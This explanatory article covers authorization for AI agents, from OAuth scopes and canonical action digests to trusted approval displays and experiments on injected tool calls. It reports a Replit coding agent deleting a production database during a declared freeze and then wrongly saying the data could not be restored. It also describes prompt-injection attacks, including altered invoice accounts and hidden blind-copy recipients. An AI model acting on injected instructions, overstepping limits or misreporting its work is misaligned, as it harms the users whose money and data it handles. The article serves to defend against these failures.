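# Authorizing and delegating specific actions to AI agents

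## Why access to a tool is not approval of an action

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a payment service, an email account or a file system. The money, email and files belong to a person or an organization, and the agent can reach them because someone gave it access. Authorization is the part of computer security that determines what each party may do with such access. It is difficult with agents because a person who lets an agent use a tool has not necessarily agreed to each action the agent takes with it.

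Many products deal with this through an approval step, in which the agent pauses before a consequential action until somebody clicks "approve". *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval while running. The click may cover one payment, or every payment the agent makes until it shuts down. A bound approval is valid only for the exact action, or the limited set of actions, that it names.

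### From a request to a tool call

Suppose that Ana asks an agent to pay a €480 invoice to her supplier, Meyer Paper, and to email the receipt to her accountant. The language model cannot move money. It produces text, and some of that text takes the form of a tool call, a structured request to an outside function with its arguments filled in. The harness, which is the software around the model, receives the call, runs it and returns the result to the model as more text. Ana's one sentence might lead to four calls:

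```
read_email(search="Meyer Paper invoice")
make_payment(payee="Meyer Paper", account="...", amount="480.00", currency="EUR")
get_receipt(payment="...")
send_email(to="...", attachment="receipt.pdf")
```

Ana didn't mention a bank account number or her accountant's address. The model takes the account number from the invoice and the address from her contacts, and it may get either one wrong. UT Austin's 2026 lecture slides, *Authorization you build*, describe a similar case in which a program has the goal "fix grades and notify everyone", and its targets and values are determined only while it runs. Ana's request is therefore much less specific than the action the harness executes.

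*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that the decision to allow an action should be made at the tool call, because the action, its target and its arguments exist together only then. The paper applies this to reading as well as writing, since a call that only fetches data still uses somebody's access.

The principal is the party whose authority an action uses. Saltzer and Schroeder, in their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, defined the principal as the entity that receives authorizations and so as "the unit of accountability". Ana is the principal for the payment. The company that operates the agent may matter too, because it sets its own policies. Ana may ask for something those policies forbid, as Surapani and colleagues note, and the operator may offer tools that a given user has no right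 to use. When Ana lets the agent pay on her behalf, she delegates, which means she gives it limited authority to act for her while both identities stay visible. The bank's records can then show that Ana's agent made the payment for her.

### Identity, permission and consent

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization establishes what that party may do. Approval is a person's decision about a particular action. If Ana's agent asks her bank to send €480 to Meyer Paper, the bank can verify the agent's credential and check that Ana has allowed the agent to make payments. Neither check shows whether she agreed to this payment.

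Systems can do the first two jobs well and leave the third undone. Kodathala had earlier built aiAuthZ, a gateway on a separate machine that tied every message to an identity and checked every tool call against a policy the agent could not read. As Kodathala and colleagues acknowledge, it had no way for a person to approve a specific action. The UT Austin slides split the work more finely, into four checks, which look like this for Ana's payment:

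| Check | What it establishes | A payment that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | The software can read the request | The amount is missing |
| Semantics | The things it names exist | No such bank account |
| Policy | This agent may request this kind of action | The agent has no permission to pay |
| Approval | A person accepted this exact action | The amount changed after Ana agreed |

An agent with permission to pay sends €4,800 to a real supplier. The payment is well formed, meaningful and within policy, but Ana never agreed to it.

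### What an OAuth scope covers

OAuth 2.0 is the common standard for delegated access on the web. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the practice that OAuth was designed to replace, in which people gave their passwords to outside applications. Those applications then had far more access than they needed, and people could shut one out only by changing the password, which shut out all of them.

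The standard separates four roles. Ana is the user, or "resource owner". The agent is the client. The bank runs an authorization server, which handles consent, and a resource server, which holds the accounts and makes the payments. The agent sends Ana's browser to the authorization server and states what access it wants. Ana logs in there, so the agent never sees her password, and she agrees or refuses. If she agrees, the server sends her browser back to the agent with a short-lived, single-use code. The agent exchanges the code for an access token, a credential that specifies what its holder may do, and attaches the token to each request. The resource server checks the token and, if it passes, carries out the request.

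OAuth 2.0 is an improvement on handing over a password. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues) has since updated the 2012 security advice and deprecated some of the less secure ways of using the standard, but the roles remain the same.

Ana's problem is the scope, the named permission that a token carries. In the 2012 standard, a scope is a list of strings separated by spaces, and the authorization server defines the strings. A bank might define one that means "make payments", with no amount or payee. Until it expires, a token with this scope fits a €480 payment to Meyer Paper, a second identical payment, or a €4,800 payment to a stranger. The sample token in the standard lasts an hour, but the client may also hold a refresh token that it can use to get another. Ana may well give her consent before the agent has opened the invoice, when there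 is no payment for her to judge.

The standard does not prevent a bank from defining a scope string for a single payment, but the client and server would then need a private convention for writing the amount and payee. In *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell use an example almost identical to Ana's. They write that scope is not sufficient for a request to transfer 45 euros to Merchant A, and their extension adds structured fields for such details.

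### Less authority, and a check on every call

Two older principles of computer security are relevant here. Least privilege means that a program should hold only the authority its job requires. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object, instead of checking only once at the start.

Least privilege is hard to apply to an agent in advance because nobody knows exactly what the job will require. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a paper on delegation among agents, observes that agents can find and use other agents while they run, which makes it impractical to govern them with methods that assume a predefined set of states. The paper treats least privilege as a first-class requirement for agents and would permit an action at run time only when a bounded delegation and a valid scope explicitly justify it. In Ana's case, that might mean the agent could pay existing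 suppliers but not add new ones. This limit reduces the damage a mistake can do, but it doesn't identify this particular invoice as one to pay.

Complete mediation requires an enforcement point, a component that checks each action against policy and approvals and then runs or blocks it. Some actions may never reach that component. Permission prompts in a harness guard only the calls that go through the harness. The UT Austin slides warn that a program that contacts an outside service directly makes no tool call, so no permission rule applies to it. An unattended program also has no one to prompt. Even when every action is checked, the check may cover too little. A bank that checks every payment only for the "make payments" scope has complete mediation but would still pay the stranger.

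### The confused deputy and prompt injection

A program with legitimate authority can end up using it on behalf of the wrong party. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy, after a story in Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* about the computer company Tymshare. Tymshare's users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

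Every check worked as designed. The compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, and it could not specify which one it was using for which file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a file and authorizes its holder to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing records would have no capability for those records to give.

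Ana's agent is also a deputy. It holds her authority to pay, and it reads documents that other people wrote. In a prompt injection, someone places instructions in such content so that the model acts on them. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, gives the example of a job applicant's CV containing a hidden instruction for a screening system to approve the candidate for interview. In Ana's case, the instruction might be in an invoice and name a different bank account. If the model follows it, the bank receives a payment request with a genuine token, under a scope that Ana granted. Surapani and colleagues classify prompt injection as a way around authorization, in which untrusted content takes on the human user's authority.

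Hardy could repair his system because a compiler's two sources of authority can be separated, but Ana's request and the invoice reach a language model as one stream of text. Developers train models to prioritise real instructions, and they build detectors for injected ones. The NCSC, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes all this work as trying to impose a distinction between instructions and data on "a technology that inherently does not distinguish between the two". It prefers to think of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the agency's advice to reduce the risk and impact instead of hoping for a complete fix, and to reconsider using a language model where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk. This advice favours limits outside the model. An invoice may mislead the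 model about an account number, but not a separate program that compares the number with the one Ana approved.

### A freeze in words and a freeze in code

An agent can exceed its instructions even when no attacker is involved. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had declared a freeze, a period in which nothing in the live system should change. By SaaStr's account, the agent received eleven warnings in capital letters. SFist (2025), a San Francisco news site, quotes another instruction, to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", which is an approval rule. The agent still deleted the live production database, including 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data himself, although the agent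 had told him that restoring it would not work.

The system's layout explains the loss better than the agent's statement that it had "panicked", which much of the coverage focused on. A language model's account of its own motives is poor evidence. Development and production shared one database, and the agent had direct access to it. The freeze existed only as text for the model to read, and no other component checked the agent's commands against it. SaaStr concluded that enforcing a true freeze "was simply impossible within Replit's architecture".

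Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and, according to Tom's Hardware, promised to separate the two databases automatically "to prevent this categorically". Replit states in its current documentation that the agent cannot modify the production database and reads it through a read-only copy. When a user publishes an update that alters the database, the platform flags any changes that could remove data and applies them only after the user approves. Because the agent lacks write permission, it cannot change the production database even if the model ignores instructions like those Lemkin wrote in capital letters.

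Ana cannot use the first half of this fix. Replit could remove its agent's access to live data because the agent could still do its coding work, but Ana's agent needs payment access to pay invoices. She has to leave that access in place and control each payment.

### A two-part test for approvals

Kodathala and colleagues offer a two-part test for whether an approval gives that control. A compromised agent must be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must be tied to the exact action that runs. They take the first condition from multi-factor authentication, where a password and a one-time code protect an account only while a thief who has one cannot easily get the other. A person who types both into the same fake login page has in effect used a single factor. The second condition comes from European payment rules, which tie the payer's authentication code to the amount and the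 payee, so changing either invalidates the code.

"Compromised" has a broad meaning here. An adversary is assumed to control the agent's memory, its tools, its chat with the user, the machine it runs on and any credential on that machine. Under this assumption, a "yes" in the agent's own chat window does not prove that the user approved, because anything able to write in the chat can supply it. *Agents of Chaos* describes a two-week exercise in which researchers attacked working agents. In one case, an agent asked for confirmation before a destructive reset and then double-checked, but both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, who did not own the agent.

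Asking Ana on her phone helps meet the first condition but may not help with the second. If she taps "allow payments for this session", the agent cannot tap for her, but her approval covers any payment in the session. A one-time code has the same weakness because it contains no information about what it approves. The problem is harder to notice when the agent writes the message shown on the phone. Ana may read "Meyer Paper, €480" and approve that description, while the actual tool call contains somebody else's account number.

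A payment can pass the test and still be unwise. As the paper points out, a person can approve a harmful action even when the screen shows it accurately. If a forged invoice convinces Ana herself that Meyer Paper has changed banks, she will approve the new account number, and the bank will make the payment she approved.

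## Describing an action so that it cannot be changed unnoticed

To tie an approval to one payment, software needs a record of that payment to compare with what the agent later tries to run. An action description is a complete record of a proposed action in a fixed format, so that equal actions give equal bytes. The software computes a digest from those bytes, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the data change. If Ana approves a payment with one digest and the agent requests a payment with another, the enforcement point can refuse the request without interpreting the difference.

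*Tool-Dispatch Finality* (2026), a draft proposal published through the internet standards body IETF, points out that approval for a whole session includes no digest of an action's arguments, so a system can treat approval of a search as approval of a transfer.

### Turning a tool call into a description

The description has to come from software that the agent cannot influence. Kodathala and colleagues built such a gateway, ASU (Agent Step-Up), which runs on a separate machine and receives every consequential tool call. ASU starts from the tool's schema, a closed list of the arguments the tool accepts and their types. For `make_payment`, the list might contain a payee, an account, an amount and a currency. ASU refuses a call that includes anything else.

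The gateway refuses a call with an unfamiliar argument because it cannot determine whether the argument is a comment or a second payee, so it cannot apply the right policy or show Ana what she is approving. Adding the argument to the digest would only let the gateway detect later changes to it. A check that reads only an email's "to" field would miss a recipient in the blind-copy field, so ASU collects every recipient, account, URL and path in a call into one list of targets. It also accepts at most one amount per call and never adds amounts together, because a negative entry could make a large payment look small. If a tool has no schema, ASU always refers the request to a person and marks it as unusual.

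Next, the gateway normalizes the values, rewriting different spellings of the same thing in one standard form. ASU makes file paths absolute, so that `receipt.pdf` and `./receipt.pdf` become the same path. It converts email addresses to lower case and reduces URLs to their scheme, host, port and path. A URL can carry instructions in its query string, the part after a question mark, so a system that removes the query string has to record it elsewhere or forbid it. ASU stores shell commands as lists of separate arguments, because spaces, quotation marks and semicolons have special meanings in a shell.

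The finished description also includes the principal, the agent, the session, the kind of effect and an expiry time. It leaves out the agent's explanation for the action, because the agent can write anything there and the explanation doesn't affect what the tool will do.

### One payment, one sequence of bytes

After normalization, the core of Ana's payment might look like this in JSON, a common text format for structured data:

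```
{
  "tool": "make_payment",
  "payee": "Meyer Paper",
  "account": "DE89370400440532013000",
  "amount": "480.00",
  "currency": "EUR"
}
```

JSON lets a program write these fields in any order and with any spacing. Another program could put the amount first and still describe the same payment, but its text would consist of different bytes and so have a different digest. A canonical encoding removes this freedom. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, also known as RFC 8785, define one for JSON. An encoder sorts the field names, including those inside nested objects, and removes the whitespace between elements. It writes numbers and special characters in one prescribed way and outputs the text in UTF-8, the usual encoding for web text. Ana's payment becomes a single line:

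```
{"account":"DE89370400440532013000","amount":"480.00","currency":"EUR","payee":"Meyer Paper","tool":"make_payment"}
```

The last step is SHA-256, a hash function that turns an input of practically any length into 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 hexadecimal characters. If D is the digest of Ana's payment, then

D = SHA-256(JCS(description))

and small changes to the original object have these results:

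| Change | Canonical line | Digest |
|---|---|---|
| The amount comes first | Identical | D |
| Extra spaces between fields | Identical | D |
| `"480.00"` becomes `"4800.00"` | One more zero | Not D |
| One digit of the account changes | One different digit | Not D |
| `"480.00"` becomes `"480.0"` | One zero fewer | Not D, although the sum is the same |

The digest for €4,800 looks nothing like D. SHA-256 is useful here because finding any two different descriptions with the same digest should be computationally infeasible, a property called collision resistance. Comparing the digests doesn't reveal which field changed, so a system also has to keep the full description. Anyone can compute a digest, so D alone doesn't show that Ana approved anything. Showing that requires a signature or some other protected record of her decision.

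The problem in the table's last row comes from the normalizer, not the encoder. RFC 8785 doesn't change the content of strings, so the normalizer must write every euro amount with two decimal places before encoding. The encoder also preserves the order of lists, so if an email goes to two people and their order doesn't matter, the normalizer has to sort them.

RFC 8785 is an informational document, not an internet standard. JSON Web Signature, an older format, keeps the bytes stable in another way, by encoding the original text in a form that other software would not normally rearrange. Canonicalizing with RFC 8785 keeps the data as ordinary JSON, which makes systems easier to document and their logs easier to read, but every program that computes the digest must follow the same rules exactly.

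### When programs encode the same data differently

Numbers are the usual cause of mismatched digests. JSON permits `480`, `480.0` and `4.8e2` for the same value, and RFC 8785 requires all three to be written as `480`. Python normally writes a floating-point 480 as `480.0`. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source project for controlling agents, specifies digests under RFC 8785 but writes floating-point numbers as Python does, as its documentation acknowledges. Kodathala and colleagues tried five sample numbers and found that three would give a different digest in a verifier written in another language. Such a mismatch blocks a payment that Ana approved, but it doesn't send money to the wrong place.

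Large numbers can cause the more dangerous error, in which two different actions get the same digest. RFC 8785 treats JSON numbers as double-precision values, a format that cannot represent every integer above 9,007,199,254,740,991. A program that reads 9007199254740993 stores it as 9007199254740992. If a bank wrote account numbers of that size as JSON numbers, an approval for one account could also match the account with the next number. Rundgren and colleagues recommend strings for long integers and note that rounding makes floating-point numbers a poor fit for money. This is why the amount in Ana's description is in quotation marks.

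Strings are safer only if software does not change them. An appendix to RFC 8785 shows a program that reads the string `"055"` as an integer and writes it back as `"55"`. In the same example, a time gains three zeros for the milliseconds. Unicode, the standard that assigns codes to characters, can also represent "é" as either one character or an "e" followed by an accent. The two look the same on a screen, but RFC 8785 preserves the difference, so they give different digests. RFC 8785 also forbids two fields with the same name in one object. Without that rule, a checking program might read the first "amount" while the payment service read the second.

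None of these failures involves a weakness in SHA-256. In *SUDP*, Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026) explain that an ambiguous encoding in their own protocol would break the link between approval and action, however strong the hash function is. They leave the choice of encoding open, with RFC 8785 as one option, but require both ends to use the same one.

### The operation record in SUDP

SUDP, the Secret-Use Delegation Protocol, is designed to let agents use a person's credentials without holding them. In Ana's case, a separate program, the custodian, would keep her bank credential. The agent makes its usual payment call with a placeholder for the credential. Software outside the agent converts the call into an operation record and sends that record to Ana. If she approves, the custodian makes the call with the real credential and returns only the result.

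Yu and colleagues define the record in three groups, which contain seven fields:

```
operation = (act, bind, valid)
act       = (type, target, scope)
bind      = (redeemer, recipient)
valid     = (expiry, multiplicity)
```

"Multiplicity" is the number of times the custodian may carry out the operation. The "target" of Ana's payment is the bank credential that the custodian will use, not Meyer Paper, which appears in the scope. The "recipient" is whoever receives a secret that leaves the custodian, so a payment has no recipient.

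| Field | Value for Ana's payment | What could happen without the field |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Use a credential | Approval to pay could serve to export the credential itself |
| Target | The credential for her business account | The money could come from her personal account |
| Scope | Payee, account number, €480, payment method | The approval would fit any payment from that account |
| Redeemer | The custodian | Another service could act on the approval |
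| Recipient | None | An exported secret could go to the wrong party |
| Expiry | 18:00 today | The agent could use the approval months later |
| Multiplicity | 1 | Meyer Paper could receive €480 twice |

A person can also set the multiplicity to infinity. This creates a standing grant, which approves a limited set of similar actions in advance. The paper suggests this for repetitive, low-risk work such as reading an inbox.

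Six of the fields are short and fairly mechanical, but a designer can leave something out of the scope, because its contents depend on the service. Suppose the bank's payment function accepts an optional execution date and the scope omits it. The agent could change the date after Ana approved, and the digest would still match. SUDP's security proof rules this out by assuming that the record contains every field that can affect the authority the custodian exercises, and that the custodian's call follows entirely from the record and the data it commits to. Someone who knows the bank's interface has to make those assumptions true and check them again whenever the bank adds an option.

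Content that is too long for the record can be represented by its digest. In the second half of Ana's request, `send_email` identifies its attachment as `receipt.pdf`, but a file keeps its name when its contents change, so the description should include the file's SHA-256 digest. UT Austin's lecture slides give a sample description for publishing a make-up quiz, which lists the quiz, the student, the opening and closing times, and a digest of the questions. It also records the preconditions that nobody has attempted the quiz and that it is still unpublished.

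### When one call can have several effects

Even an exact description of a call may not adequately describe its effect. Qi Zhang's ICML workshop paper *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* (2026) argues that approval should be tied to the effect rather than to a tool, its arguments or a permission scope. The same approved call can have a different effect when a service expands an alias, reruns a query or fills in a default value.

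In many of Ana's tasks, the arguments and their digest can stay the same while the effect differs. An email to `accounts-team` goes to whoever is on that list. If a payment call leaves out the source account, the bank may choose one. If the call asks to pay "the latest invoice", the payment service identifies the invoice when it runs the call. Bulk deletion is riskier still, because `delete_files(older_than="2 years")` contains a rule that might match three files or three thousand.

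An action's effect can fall outside what was approved because something changed between approval and execution, but the description can also be inadequate from the start. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 security advisories for flaws that three agent products had since fixed. In 12 of them, the approval failed to cover the effect even though nothing had changed between approval and execution. In the other five, the approval remained usable after the facts behind it had changed. Published advisories are not a random sample of failures, but these show that executing actions sooner after approval would not prevent all such failures.

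Zhang's remedy is EffectGuard, a program that wraps the agent's tools. It does a dry run to work out what a risky call would do without executing it, then asks the person to approve the result. Ana would see the addresses on the list or the files to be deleted. Just before execution, EffectGuard checks that the effect is still within what she approved. In tests on 1,377 tool calls proposed by language models, approval of the tool, session or arguments let through unsafe, broader effects in 7.8% of cases. EffectGuard let none through and blocked no harmless actions.

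A simpler fix would be to replace every alias and query with concrete values before asking for approval. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* found that this worked well where possible, but it was possible in only 49.0% of cases. It also missed unsafe effects when a reference pointed to something that could change or when the service supplied a default. Tool interfaces that accept references and resolve them later created far more opportunities for error than those that require concrete values.

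The 7.8% figure comes from four controlled domains, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use. EffectGuard's perfect score also depends on finding out an action's effect in advance. A database can list the rows that a deletion would remove, but an outside company may not offer a dry run.

The description can at least mark an unknown effect as unknown. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) labels each tool as a pure calculation, a read, a correctable write or a destructive change, and lists the resources it touches. For a tool that updates one calendar event, the list contains that event. If an argument is unknown when the software analyses the call, the software replaces it with a wildcard, so the entry covers every event. For Ana's files, this method would turn an unresolved deletion rule into "may delete any file", which is much more useful to show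 her than the rule alone.

### Scripts and shell commands

When a command starts other programs, its effect is harder to predict from its text. Software developers often type `npm run build`, which runs whatever script a project has listed under the name "build". The same command can run very different scripts in two projects, and someone who edits the script changes what the command does without changing the command itself.

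Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Approval Laundering*, prove that better interpretation of the command cannot fix this. Suppose a policy should allow a build that runs only local code and block one that downloads something. If the policy receives the same record for both, it must permit both with the same probability. That probability would have to be 1 for the local build and 0 for the other, which is impossible. The record must therefore include more information to distinguish the two builds.

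They then tested how much extra information helps by comparing 111 approval records with what the approved programs actually did, sorting the effects into six broad classes such as file changes and network access. With only the explicit fields, 40 records missed at least one class of effect. Adding general knowledge about each command, such as the fact that installing a package usually writes files, reduced this to 17. Adding configuration details available before the decision reduced it further to 13.

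In one case, a call to a documentation tool also contacted a remote server. A 123-byte configuration file revealed the network connection, but the approval record omitted it. Some of the general knowledge instead overstated an action's effects. In the package installation run that Zhang and colleagues describe in detail, it correctly predicted a file change but also predicted network access that never occurred.

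In a further test, they predicted effects before execution and added the predictions to the approval record. Across 17 workflows, the number of missing effects fell from ten to three. However, their policy required another approval in 17 of 18 cases, and nine of the workflows that ran had no additional class of effect. A narrower rule required another approval in only seven cases, but failed to require it in two of the seven cases where the command alone had left something out. More complete descriptions can therefore lead to many more interruptions, at least with predictions of this quality.

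Adding the script's digest to the record takes less work and reveals any edit to the script. But the digest doesn't show what the script does or whether it is harmful, and the script may download different code tomorrow while its digest stays the same. Reading the script more carefully helps only up to a point, because Rice's theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, implies that no method can determine for every program whether it will, say, delete a file.

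Several designs therefore treat code differently from ordinary arguments. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a gate that requires separate authorization for the exact effect of any content the destination will interpret, such as code. ASU attaches a warning when a command passes code directly to an interpreter. Weng's *What You Approve Is What Executes* (2026) proposes a more general rule for coding agents. As Wang's *Approval Laundering* (2026) summarizes it, the system should show every security-relevant fact that its analysis can reliably extract, and if it cannot classify an action, it should label that action uninspectable or high-risk. Under that rule, Ana's bank transfer would get a full description, because the payment function gives each argument a fixed meaning. If the agent proposed to make the same transfer by running a script it had just written,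 she would see a warning that nobody could tell in advance what the script would do.

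## Showing the person what will happen

A digest can tie Ana's approval to one exact payment, but she decides based on the text on her screen, so that text has to match the payment.

Designers of digital signatures faced this problem long before AI agents. Their principle, "what you see is what you sign", requires the signer's screen to show exactly what the signature covers. In *Robust WYSIWYS*, Josang and Alfayyadh (2008) pointed out that a signature depends on the integrity of the computer as well as the strength of the mathematics. Because it is extremely difficult to establish that an ordinary computer is sound, they considered signing on one to be untrustworthy in principle. The danger is greater when the signer doesn't control the machine and somebody else could profit from a mismatch between what the screen shows and what the signature covers.

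With an agent, nobody has to tamper with the computer, because the agent often writes the text that the person reads. Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, express the problem in a formula. Let θ(a) be the true parameters of an action, such as its recipient and amount, and let σ be the description on the screen. In the web browsers they study, ordinary confirmations compute

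σ = f(label, model text)

where the label comes from a web page and the text from the language model. An attacker who can influence either input can keep σ harmless while θ(a) is not. Security researchers call this "Lies-in-the-Loop". A sound confirmation would instead compute

σ = g(θ(a), instruction)

from the action's real parameters and the words the user typed, and would show the result where the attacker cannot alter it. A view of the action produced by software the agent cannot influence is a trusted display.

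### Three ways to ask Ana

Suppose an injected instruction has led Ana's agent to add a stranger as a blind-copy recipient of the email with her receipt. The agent's description of the email mentions only her accountant.

The agent could ask Ana "Shall I send the receipt?" in its own chat, but it could also forge her answer there. Asking her through a card on her phone prevents the forgery, but if the agent writes the card's text, the card could still mention only one recipient when there are others.

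A digest doesn't help Ana here, because the software behind the card can compute it correctly from the real tool call and her phone can sign it. She would then have a valid record of her consent to an email she knew nothing about. Kodathala and colleagues checked this case in a formal model of the protocol and found that the property "her device signed this action" held but "she approved this action" failed.

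| Design | Who writes the text | Who can answer | Recipients Ana sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question in the chat | The agent | Ana, or anything that can write in the chat | Her accountant |
| Card worded by the agent | The agent | Ana | Her accountant |
| Trusted display | Software outside the agent | Ana | Her accountant and the stranger |

Most developers who want a trusted display have to build it themselves. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten systems for running agents and found that those with structured arguments left the display to the product's developer. Only OpenClaw came with a card that made invisible characters visible and limited the length of what it showed.

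### Rules for the display

Generating the card from the action description helps, but the agent still chose the values in that description, and a badly designed card can let them mislead the reader. ASU, the gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built, therefore follows a set of display rules.

Different actions must never look alike. ASU puts each value in quotation marks and shows its type, so the truth value `true` and the word "true" appear differently. An automated test checks that descriptions with different digests produce different cards. In a test of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, prompts without this protection were identical for payments of 10 and 10,000 to different accounts.

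The card's title lists every recipient, account, web address and file path that ASU collected from the call, and ASU checks whether the user has dealt with each one before.

Invisible characters need special treatment. A long run of blanks can push the important part of a value off the screen, and some control characters reverse the order of displayed text. ASU replaces unusual characters with visible codes and a run of blanks with a marker showing how many there are. It also shortens long values, with a warning and a button to expand them. Josang and Alfayyadh's method avoided much of this problem because it applied directly only to documents in ASCII, the basic set of English letters, digits and punctuation, but Ana's suppliers may have names that cannot be written in ASCII.

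The remaining rules separate the agent's words from the gateway's. If a tool has no schema, the agent may choose argument names as well as values, and it could name an argument "Verified". ASU puts all argument names in a separate part of the card and prefixes each with `arg.`, so they cannot be mistaken for the gateway's labels. The agent's explanation goes in a closed box marked as untrusted.

A card for Ana's email, following these rules, might look like this with the box open:

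```
SEND to "office@accountant.example", "copy@stranger.example"

Risk notes
  2 recipients
  First email to "copy@stranger.example"

Arguments (names chosen by the agent)
  arg.to          "office@accountant.example"   [recipient]
  arg.bcc         "copy@stranger.example"       [recipient]
  arg.subject     "Receipt from Meyer Paper"    [text]
  arg.attachment  "receipt.pdf"                 [file]

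Agent's explanation (UNTRUSTED, may be false)
  Sending the Meyer Paper receipt to your accountant.
```

The attachment is still a weak point, because Ana cannot tell from a file's digest whether the file is her receipt. She needs a preview that trusted software produces from the same file the email will carry. People seem to want previews. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, found that almost all of them were dissatisfied with a task in which the agent sent an email without showing it to them first. It recommends a preview before any action that is irreversible or visible to outsiders.

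### Testing cards against a false account

Kodathala and colleagues used AgentDojo to measure how much the source of the text matters. The benchmark combines ordinary office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with injected instructions. They formed 609 pairs of one user task and one injected task. They replayed the benchmark's own tool calls instead of running a live agent, and inserted the injected calls just before the last consequential call of the user's task. The agent's text falsely described each injected call as the one the user was expecting.

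A program acted as the approver, refusing if what the card showed differed from the call that the user's task implied. Unwanted actions went through in 54% of pairs with cards worded by the agent (95% interval 42% to 65%) and in 3% with trusted cards (0% to 11%). In the banking tasks, the rate fell from 67% to zero. The remaining 3% were all actions that the policy allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page, so no card could have stopped them.

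The 3% rate is a best case because this approver never overlooks anything. The researchers also tried a program that believed the agent's text whenever it was on the screen. For that approver, the rate was 54% with either kind of card, because the trusted card still included the agent's explanation. Removing the explanation reduced the rate to 5%. Designers who doubt that people will heed a warning label can leave the explanation out.

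A shorter card can leave out details that the person needs to check, even if it seems easier to read. European payment rules require the payer to see the amount and the payee. Kodathala and colleagues tested a card with only those two facts, this time with a truthful agent and a simulated approver that sometimes missed differences. Unwanted actions went through 20% of the time, against 6% with the full card, because the shorter card didn't show an email's subject, body or extra recipient. The exact figures depend on assumptions about attention, such as a one-in-five chance of missing a change in the part of an email address before the @ sign. The payee and amount are most of what Ana needs to see for her payment, provided that the card identifies the payee by account number, but they would show her almost nothing about the email.

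The approver that believed the agent did better with the short card than with the full one, letting through 18% instead of 54%. The short card had no room for the agent's explanation.

In every AgentDojo test, a trusted card on the agent's own computer did as well as a card on a phone. But none of these tests compromised the computer's display, so they could hardly have shown a benefit from using the phone. If malicious software redrew Ana's laptop screen, a card on her phone would still be correct.

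### Language models as approvers

Some products ask a second language model, instead of a person, to review an agent's requests. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 models from nine companies in this role, nearly all of them released in 2026. Each model saw the user's original request and an approval request for one action. Of the approval requests, 23 were bad and 11 were harmless but looked slightly suspicious, such as a large payment the user had really asked for. The models judged each one from the agent's account alone, from a trusted card, and from a trusted card without the agent's explanation, making 6,120 decisions in total.

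The 15 models refused 30% of the bad requests when given the agent's account and 98% when given the trusted card. Every model did better with the card, and the lowest refusal rate with it (90%) was above the highest with the agent's account (52%). In one test, which resembled Ana's email, the agent didn't mention a blind copy. All 15 models approved that request when given the agent's account and refused it when given the card.

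Results by type of request help explain the difference. When the agent left out a recipient, gave a false description or hid text behind blank characters, no model refused when shown the agent's account, which contained no sign of the problem, but all of them refused when shown the card. When a web address used look-alike letters, the models refused 96% of the time even with the agent's account, because the agent had repeated the suspicious address. The card was least effective when a wrong value was visible but plausible, such as an account number with two digits swapped, and the models refused 88% of those requests.

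Ana could easily make that last mistake herself. A card can show her all 22 characters of a German account number, but she is unlikely to know Meyer Paper's by heart. A note that she has never paid this account would probably help her more than the number alone.

The trusted card also led the models to refuse 16% of the harmless requests, while they refused none when shown only the agent's account. Most of these refusals came from the test materials, where messages and files contained strings such as "<report placeholder>" instead of real content. These strings appeared only on the card. Of the 103 refusals of harmless cards, 88 gave the placeholder as a reason, and without those the refusal rate is about 2%. The placeholder cannot explain the good result on bad requests, because the models would still have caught 92% if every refusal that mentioned it counted as a miss. A real product could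 have a similar problem if its card showed an email's body as raw code instead of the message the user expects.

Removing the agent's explanation changed at most two of 34 decisions for any model, so these reviewers did not behave like the simulated approver that believed whatever the agent wrote. None of these experiments involved people, so they don't show whether Ana would behave like that approver.

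### The Verifiable Action Card

Showing the person what will happen is harder when the agent works in a web browser. The agent may pay an invoice by clicking a button, and the click contains no payee or amount. The button's label comes from the page, so it is no better evidence of what the click will do than the agent's own text.

Before a click submits a form, the Verifiable Action Card shows the person details that an ordinary confirmation may omit. Trusted code reads the form to find its destination, who will receive the money or message, the amount and any file. It displays these details in the browser's own interface, which the web page cannot change, and makes "Deny" the most prominent choice. In one test, a button marked "Save draft" submitted a transfer of 5,000. An ordinary confirmation described the action as saving a draft, while the card showed the transfer, the recipient and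 the amount.

Irshad and colleagues ran 293 trials with five language models on 24 scenarios, 13 of which were attacks. Without confirmation, 78% of attacks succeeded. A confirmation based on the button's label reduced this only to 72%, and the card reduced it to zero. Agents completed 78% of legitimate tasks with the card and 80% without confirmation.

In these trials, a script stood in for the person and refused every action the card marked as high-risk. The result of zero therefore means that the software either marked each attack that reached it as high-risk or stopped it by checking the action again as the browser sent it. The trials did not measure how often a person reading the card would refuse.

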